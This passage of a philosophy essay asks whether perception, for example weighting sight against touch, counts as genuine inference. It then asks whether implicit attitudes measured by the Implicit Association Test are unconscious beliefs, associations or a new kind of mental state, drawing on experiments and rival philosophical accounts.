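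The woman could also do the calculation on paper. That would be inference by anyone's standards, but it wouldn't change how wide the afterimage looked. We want to know whether her visual system does what she does on paper or gets the same answer in some other way.

### Combining sight and touch

Many scientists now describe perception as Bayesian inference. If H is a hypothesis about the world and E is the sensory evidence, Bayes's theorem says that

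P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E).

P(H) is the prior probability, or how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions models of vision whose priors favour slow speeds and light from overhead.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that someone looks at a block while holding it. Sight suggests that it is 50 mm high, with a variance of 4, and touch suggests 56 mm, with a variance of 8. (Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter, so sight is the more reliable sense here.) If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and no height was more probable than any other beforehand, the best estimate weights each sense by one divided by its variance:

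- weight of sight = (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/8) = 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for touch
- combined estimate = (2/3 × 50) + (1/3 × 56) = 52 mm
- combined variance = 1 ÷ (1/4 + 1/8) ≈ 2.7

The combined estimate is closer to what sight suggests, and it is more reliable than either sense alone.

In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested whether people combine the senses this way. Four people judged the height of a raised bar, which averaged 55 mm. They saw it as a random-dot stereogram and felt it between finger and thumb through devices that pushed back as a solid bar would. In each trial they examined two bars, one after the other, for a second each, and said which was taller.

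Ernst and Banks first tested touch and sight separately. By touch, people picked the taller bar 84 percent of the time when the heights differed by about 8.5 percent. To do as well by sight, they needed a difference of only 4 percent when the picture was clear, but 20 percent when the experimenters had scattered the dots heavily in depth. From these thresholds, the rule predicts a weight for sight of about 0.8 with the clear picture and about 0.15 with the noisiest one.

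The experimenters then let people use both senses and made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. As the picture became noisier, the apparent height shifted from the seen height towards the felt one, roughly as predicted. With both senses, people also discriminated heights about as finely as the rule predicts. None of them noticed the conflict. The amount of noise changed at random between trials, so whatever set the weights did so within a second.

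Four people is a small sample, but the predictions came entirely from the single-sense tests, so Ernst and Banks couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) cite the experiment as evidence that people combine sight and touch almost optimally when the seen and felt objects are in the same place.

### Inferring or conforming to a rule

The experiment doesn't show that anything in the observers applied the rule. A soap film stretched across a wire frame settles into a surface of very small area without calculating areas, and a perceptual system might likewise produce weighted averages without calculating them.

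Ernst and Banks describe a mechanism that would do this. Suppose that many visual neurons and many touch neurons each respond most to a particular height. A clear picture produces a sharp peak of activity among the visual neurons, and a noisy one produces a broad peak. If other neurons multiply the visual and touch patterns point by point, the result peaks closer to the sharper pattern's peak, as the rule requires. No part of this mechanism has to represent a variance or a weight.

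This doesn't rule out inference, since a built-in rule may be enough. But it does show that a good fit between behaviour and a Bayesian model is weak evidence about the process that produces the behaviour. *Bayesian Perception*, a critical analysis of this research, points out that most such models only describe how an ideal observer would do the task. People may come close to that ideal even if their perceptual systems use a different method.

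A poor fit is also hard to interpret. According to *The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter, people often seem to depart from ideal Bayesian inference, and limits on what the brain can compute and represent can explain the departures. That may well be right, but a theorist who can always appeal to such limits needs to say in advance which departures those limits will cause.

A better test would be to look for a single state that produces many responses, as Evans did with his toy language. If the visual system stores a prior that favours light from overhead, then training people to expect light from the left should affect other judgments that depend on lighting, without separate training for each.

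Orlandi, in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, denies that Bayesian models support the traditional view that perception is a process of construction. As Ludwig and Munroe explain it, Orlandi's position is that the visual system has physical features that make it respond in lawful ways. Evolution and the present environment have shaped these features into useful biases, which don't represent anything. A bias towards treating light as coming from above would then be more like the curve of a lens than like a premise in an inference.

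### Kiefer's case for literal inference

Kiefer argues that perception is inference in the full sense of the word. He takes his account of inference from Gilbert Harman, who holds that a person who infers revises her view as a whole, trying to make it explain more and fit together better while changing as little of it as possible. Suppose she believes that *p* and that if *p* then *q*, and then finds out that *q* is false. She gives up one of those two beliefs instead of inferring that *q*, and which one depends on what else she believes.

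On Kiefer's version, changing one's view in this way is rational because it tends to lead from truths to truths, and this tendency makes a transition an inference. The thinker doesn't have to take her premises to support her conclusion, unless "taking" means only that she regularly makes the transition. Kiefer sees no reason why consciousness should affect whether a process is reasoning.

He then argues that some computer models of perception work like this. His clearest example is Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski's 1983 network. Each unit stands for a hypothesis and is either on or off, and the chance that it is on represents the hypothesis's probability. Suppose one unit stands for the hypothesis that there is an edge at a certain place, and the prior odds of this are 1 to 4. Another unit stands for evidence that is eight times as likely if the edge is there as if it isn't. By Bayes's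 theorem, the evidence raises the odds to 8 to 4, a probability of 2/3.

The network gets the same answer by adding logarithms. The edge unit's threshold contributes ln(1/4), or about −1.39, and its connection to the active evidence unit contributes ln 8, or about 2.08. The total is 0.69, and the unit switches on with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.69) ≈ 2/3.

When many connected units do this together, the network tends to settle into a combination of hypotheses that fits the input and violates few of the constraints between them. Kiefer regards this as an increase in the kind of coherence Harman described.

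Kiefer's account seems too generous to associations. The woman who learned from a recording to go from "It is Monday and the museum is shut" to "It is Monday" can never go from a truth to a falsehood that way. Kiefer could answer that we should assess the process that gave her the habit, which could just as easily have given her a bad one. But he doesn't want a sharp boundary between association and inference anyway. He notes that the strength of an association often depends on how regularly two things have occurred together, which is also what supports a simple inductive inference.

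An account based on truth-preservation also seems to leave no room for the fact that people reason badly in systematic ways. Kiefer suggests that they reason well about the wrong problem. For example, someone who ignores how rare a disease is may be reasoning correctly from the assumption that half the population has it. This suggestion saves the account but makes it hard to say that anyone ever follows a bad rule.

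Kiefer also holds that perceptual inference is personal-level and isn't confined to a module. He cites evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, affects activity in visual areas while people recognise objects. This shows that higher-level processing has some influence on vision, but the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. If her visual system were adjusting her total view for coherence, we would expect the measurement to have more effect on how the lines look. Kiefer could say that the incoming signal is too strong for her knowledge to overrule, but the lines look unequal even when she is certain they are equal.

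### Whose inference is it?

Michael Rescorla agrees with Kiefer that perceptual inferences are real, but he thinks the perceptual system makes them. In a 2015 passage that Ludwig and Munroe quote, he says there is "no good sense" in which the thinker herself does. His example is a painter who notices the light reaching her eye but still has no access to the steps by which her perceptual system gets from retinal input to the colour of a surface.

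Research on reasoning gives a further reason to separate a person's inferences from those of her perceptual system. Suppose that 2.5 percent of people have a disease, and that a test for it is wrong 5 percent of the time, whether or not the person tested has it. A person who tests positive has only about a 33 percent chance of having the disease, but someone who forgets how rare it is will think she probably has it. The *Encyclopedia* points out that her perceptual system may follow Bayes's rule even if she doesn't. If the two handle prior probabilities so differently, it is hard to see the perceptual system's inferences as hers.

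In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), Rescorla defends realism about these models. He thinks that when a Bayesian model explains something successfully, we have good reason to believe that it describes actual mental states and processes at least approximately. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Inference and Consciousness*, a book to which he contributed, he compares this with believing in gravity because physics succeeds. The reviewer finds the comparison overstated, since Bayesian psychology has achieved far less than physics or chemistry.

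### Ludwig and Munroe's argument

Ludwig and Munroe accept that perceptual systems process information in complicated ways, but they argue in three steps that this processing doesn't include genuine inferences by a module.

1. **An inference needs a subject.** Someone has to meet the taking condition, even if only by being disposed to treat the step as correct. She also has to have beliefs or similar attitudes as premises and possess the concepts involved. The perceiver often doesn't meet these conditions, since a child can see sizes correctly without having the concept of a visual angle. The subject would therefore have to be a smaller agent inside her, a homunculus.
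2. **A module doesn't qualify.** Beliefs guide action in the light of preferences, but a visual module has no more preferences than a heart does, although both have functions. Having a concept also involves being able to use it on different subjects. To reason with Emmert's law, a module would need concepts of angle, distance, size and multiplication, yet it uses them for only one task.
3. **A reasoning module wouldn't explain much anyway.** If we explain its reasoning by positing smaller reasoners inside it, we face the same question about them, and so on without end. If we can explain its reasoning without mentioning further inferences, we could have explained the person's perception that way from the start, and the module's inferences are dispensable.

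Ludwig and Munroe raise a separate problem for Bayesian models. Bayes's theorem gives each possible height of the bar a probability, but people see the bar as having one height. Modellers usually address this by having the system choose the height that minimises the expected loss from error. They compare this with Pascal's wager, in which someone decides that believing in God is worthwhile without inferring that God exists. Errors also harm the person rather than her visual system, so it isn't clear whose decision this is.

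The second step is convincing as a claim about belief, because a visual module has nothing like the range of desires and concepts that beliefs draw on. But to reach a conclusion about inference, Ludwig and Munroe also need the principle that only beliefs and similar attitudes can be premises. Stich gave up that principle, and Rescorla can too. He can say that the perceptual system assigns probabilities to hypotheses without believing anything in the full sense.

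Kiefer would reject the first step. He thinks a person can make the inference without having the scientist's concepts, and he points out that it is just as hard to say exactly what a dog believes. Ludwig and Munroe find it implausible that a child infers anything from premises about angles. Their doubt seems reasonable unless someone can show that the child uses the information for more than seeing sizes.

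Dennett would answer the third step with the standard reply that the homunculi become less clever at each level. He also argued, in a passage quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, that parts of the brain do things enough like guessing and deciding "to warrant stretching" those words to cover them. Ludwig and Munroe reply that even a stupid homunculus needs concepts to reason, and that these concepts are unlikely to become simpler at lower levels because they are the ones theorists use to describe each level's input and output.

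A better reply is that explaining something at a lower level doesn't make it dispensable. Neuroscientists may one day be able to describe only a woman's neurons and thereby explain how she multiplies two numbers, but she will still have multiplied them. Ludwig and Munroe could answer that we have other evidence of her multiplication, because she can tell us about it. Our only reason to believe in inaccessible inferences is that they would help explain perception. So we have to ask whether describing visual states by what they represent explains anything that describing their causes doesn't.

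### "Representation" as a technical term

A vision scientist might say that she never meant "inference" or "representation" in the ordinary sense. Ludwig and Munroe think this is the only tenable version of the theory. In their view, though, she then has to define her terms, and her definitions will have little to do with the ordinary notions.

Someone might say that an inner state represents something the way part of a map does, because relations among such states match relations among things in the world. Kiefer relies on this idea in his reply to Orlandi. Ludwig and Munroe object that matching isn't enough, since one row of parked cars may match the next without representing it. A map represents a city because someone uses it to find their way around. A perceiver doesn't use the states in her visual system this way, and Ludwig and Munroe have already argued that there is no smaller agent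 inside her to do it for her.

They therefore recommend calling such processes "ratiomorphic", a term from the psychologist Egon Brunswik that roughly means "having the form of reasoning". A process is ratiomorphic if its causal structure corresponds to a piece of reasoning that would lead from the input to a generally useful percept. Its inner states don't have to represent anything. Thinking of it as reasoning still helps us predict illusions such as the Ames room and know what kind of mechanism to look for in the brain.

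Rescorla argues that successful Bayesian models describe mental states by what they represent, so we can't keep the explanations and drop the representations. The sight and touch experiment gives this some support, because averaging 50 and 56 makes sense if both are estimates of the same bar's height, but not if one is an estimate of its weight. Ludwig and Munroe could reply that it is enough to say that both signals normally vary with the bar's height and that evolution or learning has connected them accordingly.

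Ludwig and Munroe have more difficulty with mistakes inside the process. Suppose the bar is 52 mm high, and the estimates from sight and touch are 50 and 56 mm, as before. The final estimate is right, although both earlier estimates were wrong. Ludwig and Munroe accept that the final percept represents the bar, so they can call it accurate, but if the earlier states represent nothing, they can't call those states inaccurate. They can say that each state would normally have resulted from a different height. That may be enough to predict what people will see, but it comes close to giving the states content. Under the content test, the record of disparity had content on similar grounds.

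The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks that Rescorla and his opponents disagree less than they seem to. Rescorla treats ideal Bayesian models as a starting point and accepts that some of their assumptions are known to be false. Someone could agree with that and still expect a later theory to describe computations of a similar form instead of inferences. The two sides would still disagree about whether the later theory should keep the representations.

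### A continuum of rational transitions

In *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, Laukaityte and Colombo (2025) think that philosophers should adjust their account of inference to fit successful science. They define inference as a rationally evaluable transition from input and current representations to an output representation, in the context of information that matters to the organism. Inference in this sense doesn't require consciousness, language or a built-in logic, so perceptual systems, non-human organisms and perhaps some artificial systems can infer.

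Laukaityte and Colombo defend this wider sense of "inference" against the possible objection that it abandons the word's original meaning. They admit that Helmholtz himself distinguished his "unconscious conclusions" from conscious ones, but point out that scientists have used the wider sense productively for more than a century. Their standard of rationality is ecological, meaning that an inference is good to the extent that it makes efficient use of regularities in the environment, given the organism's needs and goals.

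This gives them an answer to the comparison with Pascal's wager. Ludwig and Munroe conclude that if the system chooses a height partly by weighing the consequences of error, it isn't simply inferring what the world is like. Laukaityte and Colombo accept that there is no sharp line between working out what is true and working out what to do, because they think inferences outside formal logic always serve some goal.

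They also deny that there is a sharp boundary between inference and association. On their view, transitions lie on a continuum from merely causal ones to conscious reasoning in language. A reader of their post objected that if every system that turns inputs into outputs can count as inferring, nothing distinguishes inference from causation. This overstates the proposal, because a transition also has to connect representations and be open to rational assessment. A continuum can also have clearly different ends, as the one between childhood and adulthood does.

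The objection is harder to answer if we ask what counts as a representation. After someone eats a salty meal, her kidneys excrete more salt. This response is efficient, suits her needs and depends on information that matters to her. If the kidneys represent the amount of salt in her blood, Laukaityte and Colombo's definition seems to imply that they infer how much to remove. If they don't, we need to know why the visual system's record of an angle counts as a representation. Kiefer faces a similar worry, because he accepts that we can interpret any system of interdependent variables as a set of propositions. He replies that his account of inference is only as trivial as the account of representation it is paired with, but he doesn't defend a full account of representation.

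### What the accounts of inference say about the two examples

Boghossian excludes everything the visual system does, so he wouldn't count the scaling of the afterimage or the weighting of sight and touch as inference. He allows that what people call inference in the visual system may fit a looser notion, which covers transitions that depend on what states represent. Wright's account also excludes both cases, since a visual angle isn't the woman's own reason for seeing the afterimage as 3.5 cm wide.

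For Smithies, it matters which inputs a person can access. The woman can report how far away the wall looks, but she has no similar access to the angle as her visual system records it, so the scaling starts partly from a state that isn't hers. Ernst and Banks's observers could judge the bar by sight alone or by touch alone. When they used both, they didn't notice that the two senses disagreed, which suggests that they no longer had access to the separate estimates. Siegel would exclude both processes unless their inputs can make the resulting judgment better or worse founded.

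Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would probably also exclude both, because neither multiplying an angle by a distance nor averaging two heights is a step in logic.

Kiefer counts both processes as inferences by the perceiver if their states represent things and the transitions tend to preserve truth. Rescorla would attribute the weighting of sight and touch to the perceptual system if the Bayesian explanation holds up, and could say the same about the afterimage if a Bayesian model explained that too. Laukaityte and Colombo can accept both as inferences and place them some way from conscious reasoning. Ludwig and Munroe say that both have the form of reasoning, but that only the person who works out the width on paper is inferring it.

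## Implicit attitudes as a test case for unconscious belief

Crane and Farkas discuss Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, a white professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but behaves in ways that suggest otherwise. For instance, she is more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when a white student does. The state behind her surprise seems to contradict her opinion about race and intelligence. In the stereogram case, the visual system's record of displacement on the retinas doesn't conflict with anything the viewer thinks, because she has no opinion about that displacement.

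Philosophers have described implicit attitudes as unconscious beliefs, associations, likings, or a kind of state that needs a new name. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know what implicit attitudes respond to and what they affect. Psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on this.

### How response times become a score

The best-known implicit measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* explains that implicit measures are meant to reduce people's reliance on introspection and their ability to answer strategically. In the race version of the IAT, participants use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one stage, white faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces with unpleasant words. In another, the pairings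 are reversed.

Suppose she takes 700 milliseconds on average when white faces share a key with pleasant words, and 850 when Black faces do. To get her score, researchers divide the difference by the standard deviation of all her response times at both stages. If that is 300 milliseconds, then

score = (850 − 700) ÷ 300 = 0.5.

A score of zero would mean the pairing made no difference. Because the test compares two groups, a score of 0.5 could come from warmth towards white people, coldness towards Black people, or both. Goedderz (2023) calls what we infer from such a test an implicit *evaluation*, a term that leaves open what kind of state produced it. The implicit attitude is the underlying state that produces the evaluation.

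In *Implicit Social Cognition* (2020), Greenwald and Lai report that the parts of an IAT agree fairly well within one sitting (averaging about 0.80), but scores from two sittings correlate at only about 0.50. Someone who scores one standard deviation above the average today will therefore tend to score only half a standard deviation above it next time. We can learn little about an individual from one sitting, although the average for a large group can still be informative.

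Unreliable scores also make implicit and explicit attitudes look less closely related than they are. Goedderz cites a meta-analysis in which implicit measures and self-reports correlated at 0.24. If self-report scores correlated at 0.75 between sittings, and all the change between sittings on both measures were noise, the attitudes themselves would correlate at about 0.39. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites research in which race IATs and self-reports seemed to measure the same underlying attitude. We therefore can't assume that everyone whose implicit score conflicts with their self-report has two conflicting states.

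The link between implicit attitudes and behaviour is also weak. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi et al., 2019) combined 217 research reports and found an average correlation of about 0.10 between the two. However, *Why implicit attitudes are (probably) not beliefs* (Madva, 2015) cites a Swedish study in which employers who implicitly associated Arab Muslims with laziness and incompetence were less likely to contact applicants from that group.

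### Can people tell what their implicit attitudes are?

Many psychologists assumed that implicit attitudes were unconscious. Gawronski (2019) traces the Implicit Association Test (IAT) to research on implicit memory, in which experiences that people don't remember still affect what they do. The low correlation between IAT scores and self-reports seemed to confirm the assumption, but a person may notice a reaction and leave it out of her answer. Goedderz describes someone who feels more negative about a Black person than a white one, then thinks of her Black friends and her egalitarian principles, and reports no bias.

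In 2014, as Goedderz recounts, Adam Hahn and colleagues tested this by asking people to predict their scores on five IATs, which compared ordinary white adults with Black people, Latinos, Asians, children and celebrities. Participants first rated how warmly they felt towards several groups, then made their predictions, and then took the tests. Across four studies, the correlation between each participant's five predictions and five scores averaged 0.54. People predicted about equally well however much they knew about the test, and whether the researchers described implicit attitudes as their true attitudes or as associations they had picked up from their culture.

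Knowing how people in their society usually score explained some of the participants' accuracy in predicting their own scores, but apparently not all of it. Hahn and colleagues compared each person's scores with the predictions of another participant chosen at random. Those predictions were less accurate than the person's own, which also added information that the other participant's lacked. In one study, participants' own predictions also added information beyond their guesses about how the average student would score.

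*Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* (Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, 2024) combined 17 replications and found a corrected average correlation of 0.56 (0.61 in the laboratory and 0.37 online). Hahn conducted or closely supervised all 17, so independent replications would be valuable. *Awareness and Calibration* (Goedderz and Hahn, 2024) found similar accuracy for foods and social groups, although people's food preferences follow a shared pattern less closely. *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes* (Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn, 2022) found high accuracy for gender stereotypes, and *Further Evidence for Awareness of Implicit Attitudes* (2025) reports accurate predictions for other implicit measures.

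People might still be predicting their scores from what they know about themselves, without detecting the attitudes directly. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined* describes eight experiments that addressed this, with 6,794 participants. The researchers created new attitudes toward unfamiliar targets and pushed the implicit and explicit evaluations in opposite directions. On average, participants' predictions followed their explicit evaluations. Among participants whose two evaluations diverged, predictions had almost no relation to implicit scores (a coefficient of 0.06, compared with 0.35 for the others).

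This is good evidence that people often infer their scores, but weaker evidence about attitudes they have had for years. In Goedderz's account, people become aware of a reaction only if it is strong enough and they attend to it, and an attitude created in a few minutes may produce very little feeling. Gawronski and Corneille (2024) reviewed the wider literature in *Unawareness of attitudes, their environmental causes, and their behavioral effects* and found surprisingly little strong evidence that people are unaware of their attitudes. For familiar groups, then, we shouldn't treat an implicit attitude as inaccessible without further evidence.

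Juliet might correctly predict that she will be slower when Black faces share a key with pleasant words, but she will still sincerely say no if someone asks her whether white people are more intelligent. So she is aware of her own reactions but fails Stich's test, which requires that she would assent to the content of the supposed belief. She would also fail Smithies's test, because she has no disposition to feel convinced that white people are more intelligent.

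She may also know her reactions and still deny that she is biased. Hahn's participants predicted their own patterns well, yet on average they thought they were less biased than the other participants, which can't be true of a whole group. Goedderz and Hahn found that people tended to call biases about social groups "mild" when they would have called equally strong food preferences "moderate" or "strong".

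### Arguments, corrections and hidden words

People can control their IAT scores to some extent, and even fake them, but this is only managerial control. The evidence on evaluative control and the input side of integration comes from experiments that give people new reasons or information.

Briñol, Petty and McCaslin describe such a test in *Changing Attitudes on Implicit Versus Explicit Measures* (2009). Students read either strong or weak arguments for hiring more African American professors. When the students thought carefully about them, the strong arguments shifted their IAT scores more than the weak ones did. Both sets paired the same group with favourable claims, so a simple association should have changed about equally in both cases.

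Plain statements can also change IAT scores. *Repeated Evaluative Pairings and Evaluative Statements* (Kurdi and Banaji, 2017) reports six experiments with 6,492 participants. Some participants saw members of a group paired with pleasant or unpleasant pictures, while others were only told to expect these pairings. The statement alone changed scores more than the repeated pairings did.

First impressions can be harder to reverse. Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (*Easier Done Than Undone*, 2006) taught people to prefer one invented group to another, then told them the two had been mixed up. Their stated preferences switched, but their implicit ones largely stayed the same. Mann and Ferguson (*Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, 2015) had more success by changing the meaning of what people had already learned. Participants read that a man called Francis West had broken into his neighbours' houses and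 taken precious things. They later learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were children. Their implicit evaluations of West went from negative to positive. Reading about an unrelated heroic act didn't have this effect.

A well-known experiment gives only weak support to the view that implicit attitudes form separately from what people consciously learn, because later attempts to replicate it failed. In 2006 Robert Rydell and colleagues showed people photographs of a man called Bob and described his good deeds, but flashed negative words before each photograph too briefly to recognise. Participants said that they liked Bob, but their IAT scores suggested the opposite. Madva bases an example on this experiment, in which a woman called Madeleine also sits further from Bob and makes less eye contact with him, though he notes that the experiment itself measured IAT scores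 and not this kind of behaviour. Heycke and colleagues repeated the experiment twice for *Of Two Minds or One?* (2018), and the implicit scores did not follow the hidden words either time.

Most of these experiments used invented people or groups. In 2014, Lai and colleagues tested 17 brief interventions on long-standing racial preferences, with 17,021 participants. Eight reduced implicit bias, mainly by presenting counterexamples to stereotypes, pairing Black people with good things or giving participants strategies for overriding their bias. Asking people to consider egalitarian values didn't work. In a 2016 follow-up with 6,321 participants, nine interventions all reduced bias immediately, but none had a detectable effect a few hours or days later.

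*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai et al., 2019) combines such results from 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures changed implicit measures, but often by less than 0.3 of a standard deviation, and selective publication may have inflated even that figure. Procedures that linked concepts, invoked goals or strained people's mental resources tended to work best. Most studies used a single short session and measured only immediate effects.

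Forscher and colleagues also found no sign that changes in implicit measures led to changes in behaviour. If implicit attitudes guided action as beliefs do, changing them should change what people do, so this is evidence against their playing that role. The evidence isn't decisive, because an effect on behaviour could easily go undetected when the changes are small and the measure is noisy.

### Association or unconscious belief?

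Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, uses such findings to argue for unconscious belief. He reasons that if implicit biases are associations, they should change through extinction or counterconditioning (pairing the group with things of the opposite value), but not through hearing a good argument. If a good argument does change them, he concludes, something more like a belief must be involved.

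In one experiment he relies on, Gawronski, Walther and Blank (2005) first gave participants a good or bad impression of one person and then told them whom that person liked or disliked. If the first person was unpleasant and disliked a second person, participants tended to have a *positive* implicit evaluation of the second. An association should have made that evaluation doubly negative, because it would link the second person both to someone unpleasant and to dislike. Participants seemed instead to reason that the enemy of a bad person is probably good. The effect appeared only when they had formed their impression of the first person before learning about the relationship.

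"Association" can mean several things, however. Thompson reports that Mandelbaum distinguishes between learning something through repeated pairing, moving from one thought to another by association, and having a state whose structure is just a link between two ideas. An implicit attitude could be associative in one of these ways but not another. For example, Juliet may have absorbed a stereotype from films that repeatedly showed Black characters in certain roles, but she may still have stored it as a claim about Black people.

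For the same reason, a successful argument doesn't show that association plays no part. Byrd (2019) argues in *What we can and can't infer about implicit bias from debiasing experiments* that if some genuinely non-associative interventions change implicit bias, then both the traditional associative view and its recent rival are false, which would leave either an interactionist view or a more minimal one. The experiments fit an interactionist view fairly well, since both pairings and statements changed people's scores.

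The persistence of long-standing bias is harder for the belief view to explain. If Juliet's attitude is a belief, we would expect it to go away when she considers the evidence against it. Bendaña (2021), in *Implicit Attitudes Are (Probably) Beliefs*, appeals to a fragmented mind, in which the implicit belief and the evidence needn't interact. *The rational dynamics of implicit thought* argues that explanations based only on how people store beliefs are too narrow, and looks instead at irrational and arational transitions between beliefs and other states. For example, Juliet may absorb the evidence, but then feel anxious when she meets a Black student and return to her old expectation. This could explain why an intervention wears off within days, but we would need evidence that such transitions occur.

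### Madva's objection from logical form

Madva thinks critics of the belief view have often required too much of beliefs. If beliefs had to change readily with the evidence or be available for reflection, then animals, infants and stubborn adults would have far fewer beliefs. He proposes a weaker condition, that a belief must be sensitive to the logical form of other thoughts. Roughly, it has to respond to what a thought means, including the effect of words like "not" and "if", and not just to which ideas occur together.

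In Madva's example, Madeleine's friend tells her that John is not a mason, and she asks what sort of mason he is. If she was only distracted, she will correct herself once she pays attention, and her attitudes can still be beliefs. But suppose that every time her friend repeats that John isn't a mason, she becomes more inclined to treat him as one. She is responding to "John" and "mason" and ignoring how the sentence connects them. Madva concludes that at least one of the states involved isn't sensitive to logical form.

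By contrast, someone who refuses to believe bad news about a close friend may be irrational, but she has understood the news and sees that it conflicts with what she thinks of him. Her attitudes satisfy Madva's condition. The response must also differ when the thought differs, so a state that produces the right response by luck doesn't qualify. If Madeleine would ask the same question whether her friend said that John was a mason or that he wasn't, her question isn't a sign of understanding, even when John is a mason.

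Some experiments suggest that implicit attitudes behave like Madeleine in the odd version of her story. In *When "Just Say No" Is Not Enough* (2008), Gawronski, Deutsch and colleagues gave people extensive practice in rejecting stereotypes. This increased participants' implicit stereotyping, whereas practice in affirming the opposite of the stereotype reduced it. Madva suggests that implicit attitudes respond only to which things people think of, see or hear together. If so, telling yourself that old people aren't bad drivers would strengthen your association between old people and bad driving.

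This suggestion can also explain some of the evidence for unconscious belief. A student who thinks carefully about a strong argument has more favourable thoughts about Black professors than one who reads a weak argument. Her implicit attitude may respond to these thoughts without responding to the logic that led to them. In the experiment about enemies, participants might consciously conclude that the second person is good, and their implicit attitude might then respond to that conclusion.

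Defenders of the belief view can respond by citing Hu, Gawronski and Balas (2017), who showed people pictures of medical products together with health conditions and told them that the products either caused or prevented those conditions. This information affected people's explicit evaluations whether they received it before the pictures or with each one, but it affected their implicit evaluations only when it came with each picture. So implicit evaluations seem to be sometimes sensitive to the difference between "causes" and "prevents", which is hard to reconcile with Madva's claim that they are wholly insensitive to logical form.

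Madva could say that participants consciously thought "this one is good" about products that prevented illness. He could explain the change in attitudes to Francis West in the same way, if participants reconsidered each break-in and thought of it as a rescue. This explanation is possible, but a similar appeal to conscious thought could explain away any apparent evidence of logical sensitivity. To test it, we would need an experiment that gives people the information but keeps them from consciously drawing the evaluative conclusion. If their implicit evaluations still depended on whether a product caused or prevented illness, Madva would be wrong. He acknowledges that gaps in the research leave the question open.

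A second reply is to question the condition itself. According to the Spinozan theory, people believe a claim first and reject it afterwards. If so, ordinary beliefs would also handle negation badly, at least when people are tired or hurried, and a fast test would test people before they had finished rejecting the stereotype. This explains poor performance on the test better than it explains why practice in rejecting stereotypes made people's scores worse. Someone who relies on this reply should predict that careful, effortful rejection lowers implicit bias even when mechanical rejection doesn't.

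### Aliefs, patchy endorsements and likings

Implicit attitudes may be a third kind of state, neither beliefs nor simple associations. The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls them aliefs. An alief is roughly an innate or habitual tendency to respond to how things appear, often with a feeling attached. Gendler describes it as associative, automatic and arational. On this view, the visitor to the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon believes that it is safe but alieves that it isn't.

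Thompson explains the difference with Gendler's example of a charging bull. If information about the bull could change what you want to do, your response comes from belief and desire. If no information could separate your picture of the bull from your urge to run, your response comes from an alief, which joins the two in a single unit. Unlike beliefs, which change with the evidence, aliefs change the way habits do, for example through conditioning.

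In a passage that Thompson quotes, Schwitzgebel replies that this "considerably overdraws the distinction". Habits and automatic responses often adjust to evidence, while people's stated opinions often don't. The experiment with Francis West supports him, because one new fact turned a negative implicit response into a positive one without retraining.

Levy (2015), in *Neither fish nor fowl*, argues that implicit attitudes are a different new kind of mental state. He accepts that they have propositional structure, so they represent something as being so and don't just link two ideas. But he thinks they respond too patchily to other mental states to be beliefs, and he calls them patchy endorsements. A post on his view, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, adds that beliefs make a systematic and predictable difference to behaviour and implicit attitudes don't. Levy's description fits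 the mixed results better than Gendler's, but it is less helpful for predicting them, since we can't use it to tell in advance which arguments or corrections will work.

Thompson warns against adding new kinds of state too quickly. Anyone who introduces one should be able to distinguish it from existing kinds and use it to explain something they can't explain. He doubts that aliefs meet either requirement. Automaticity, integration and responsiveness to evidence all come in degrees, so a state with a little less of each may just be an unusual belief. If aliefs instead have no integration or responsiveness to evidence at all, they become hard to distinguish from reflexes.

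Thompson also thinks that if we posit one new kind of mental state, we will soon have to posit another. Gendler presents aliefs as forerunners of beliefs, so we might expect young children to attribute aliefs to other people before they can attribute beliefs. But experiments that track infants' gaze suggest that infants already expect people to act on false representations of the world. This doesn't fit aliefs, which Gendler says are insensitive to the possibility that appearances mislead. We would then need a further kind of state, which Thompson jokingly calls "celief", for what infants attribute. He prefers to say that they attribute beliefs.

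Thompson offers two explanations of Juliet, the egalitarian with a biased score, that use only familiar kinds of mental state. She may sincerely accept that the races are equal but implicitly believe that they aren't. Or she may believe that they are equal, while a subdoxastic state affects her behaviour. The prediction studies give some support to the first explanation, since he expects implicit beliefs to be accessible to consciousness and subdoxastic states not to be. But the familiar kinds don't fit perfectly either, because an implicit belief should lead to assent when the question comes up, and Juliet still denies that the races are unequal.

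Schwitzgebel holds that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equally intelligent, much as Geraldine was about her son. He therefore doesn't need to posit a new kind of state or a hidden belief. His account describes Juliet accurately, but it doesn't explain why an intervention works or wears off, so a psychologist would still want to know what produces her dispositions.

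All of these proposals may be mistaken about what sort of content implicit attitudes have. Crane and Farkas point out that psychologists use "attitude" for likes and dislikes. Someone who favours men when hiring may be fully convinced that women are just as able, but feel more comfortable with men. We can criticise his preference, but it isn't true or false and needn't involve any belief about ability. An IAT that pairs faces with pleasant and unpleasant words may measure only such a preference. A test that pairs men and women with particular traits or occupations is more likely to measure something that could be a belief. In *Implicit Bias as Mental Imagery*, Nanay (2021) suggests that bias instead works through mental imagery, which is neither a propositional attitude nor a mere association. On this view, Juliet might picture a white person whenever she thinks of a brilliant student.

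### Which disagreements could more data settle?

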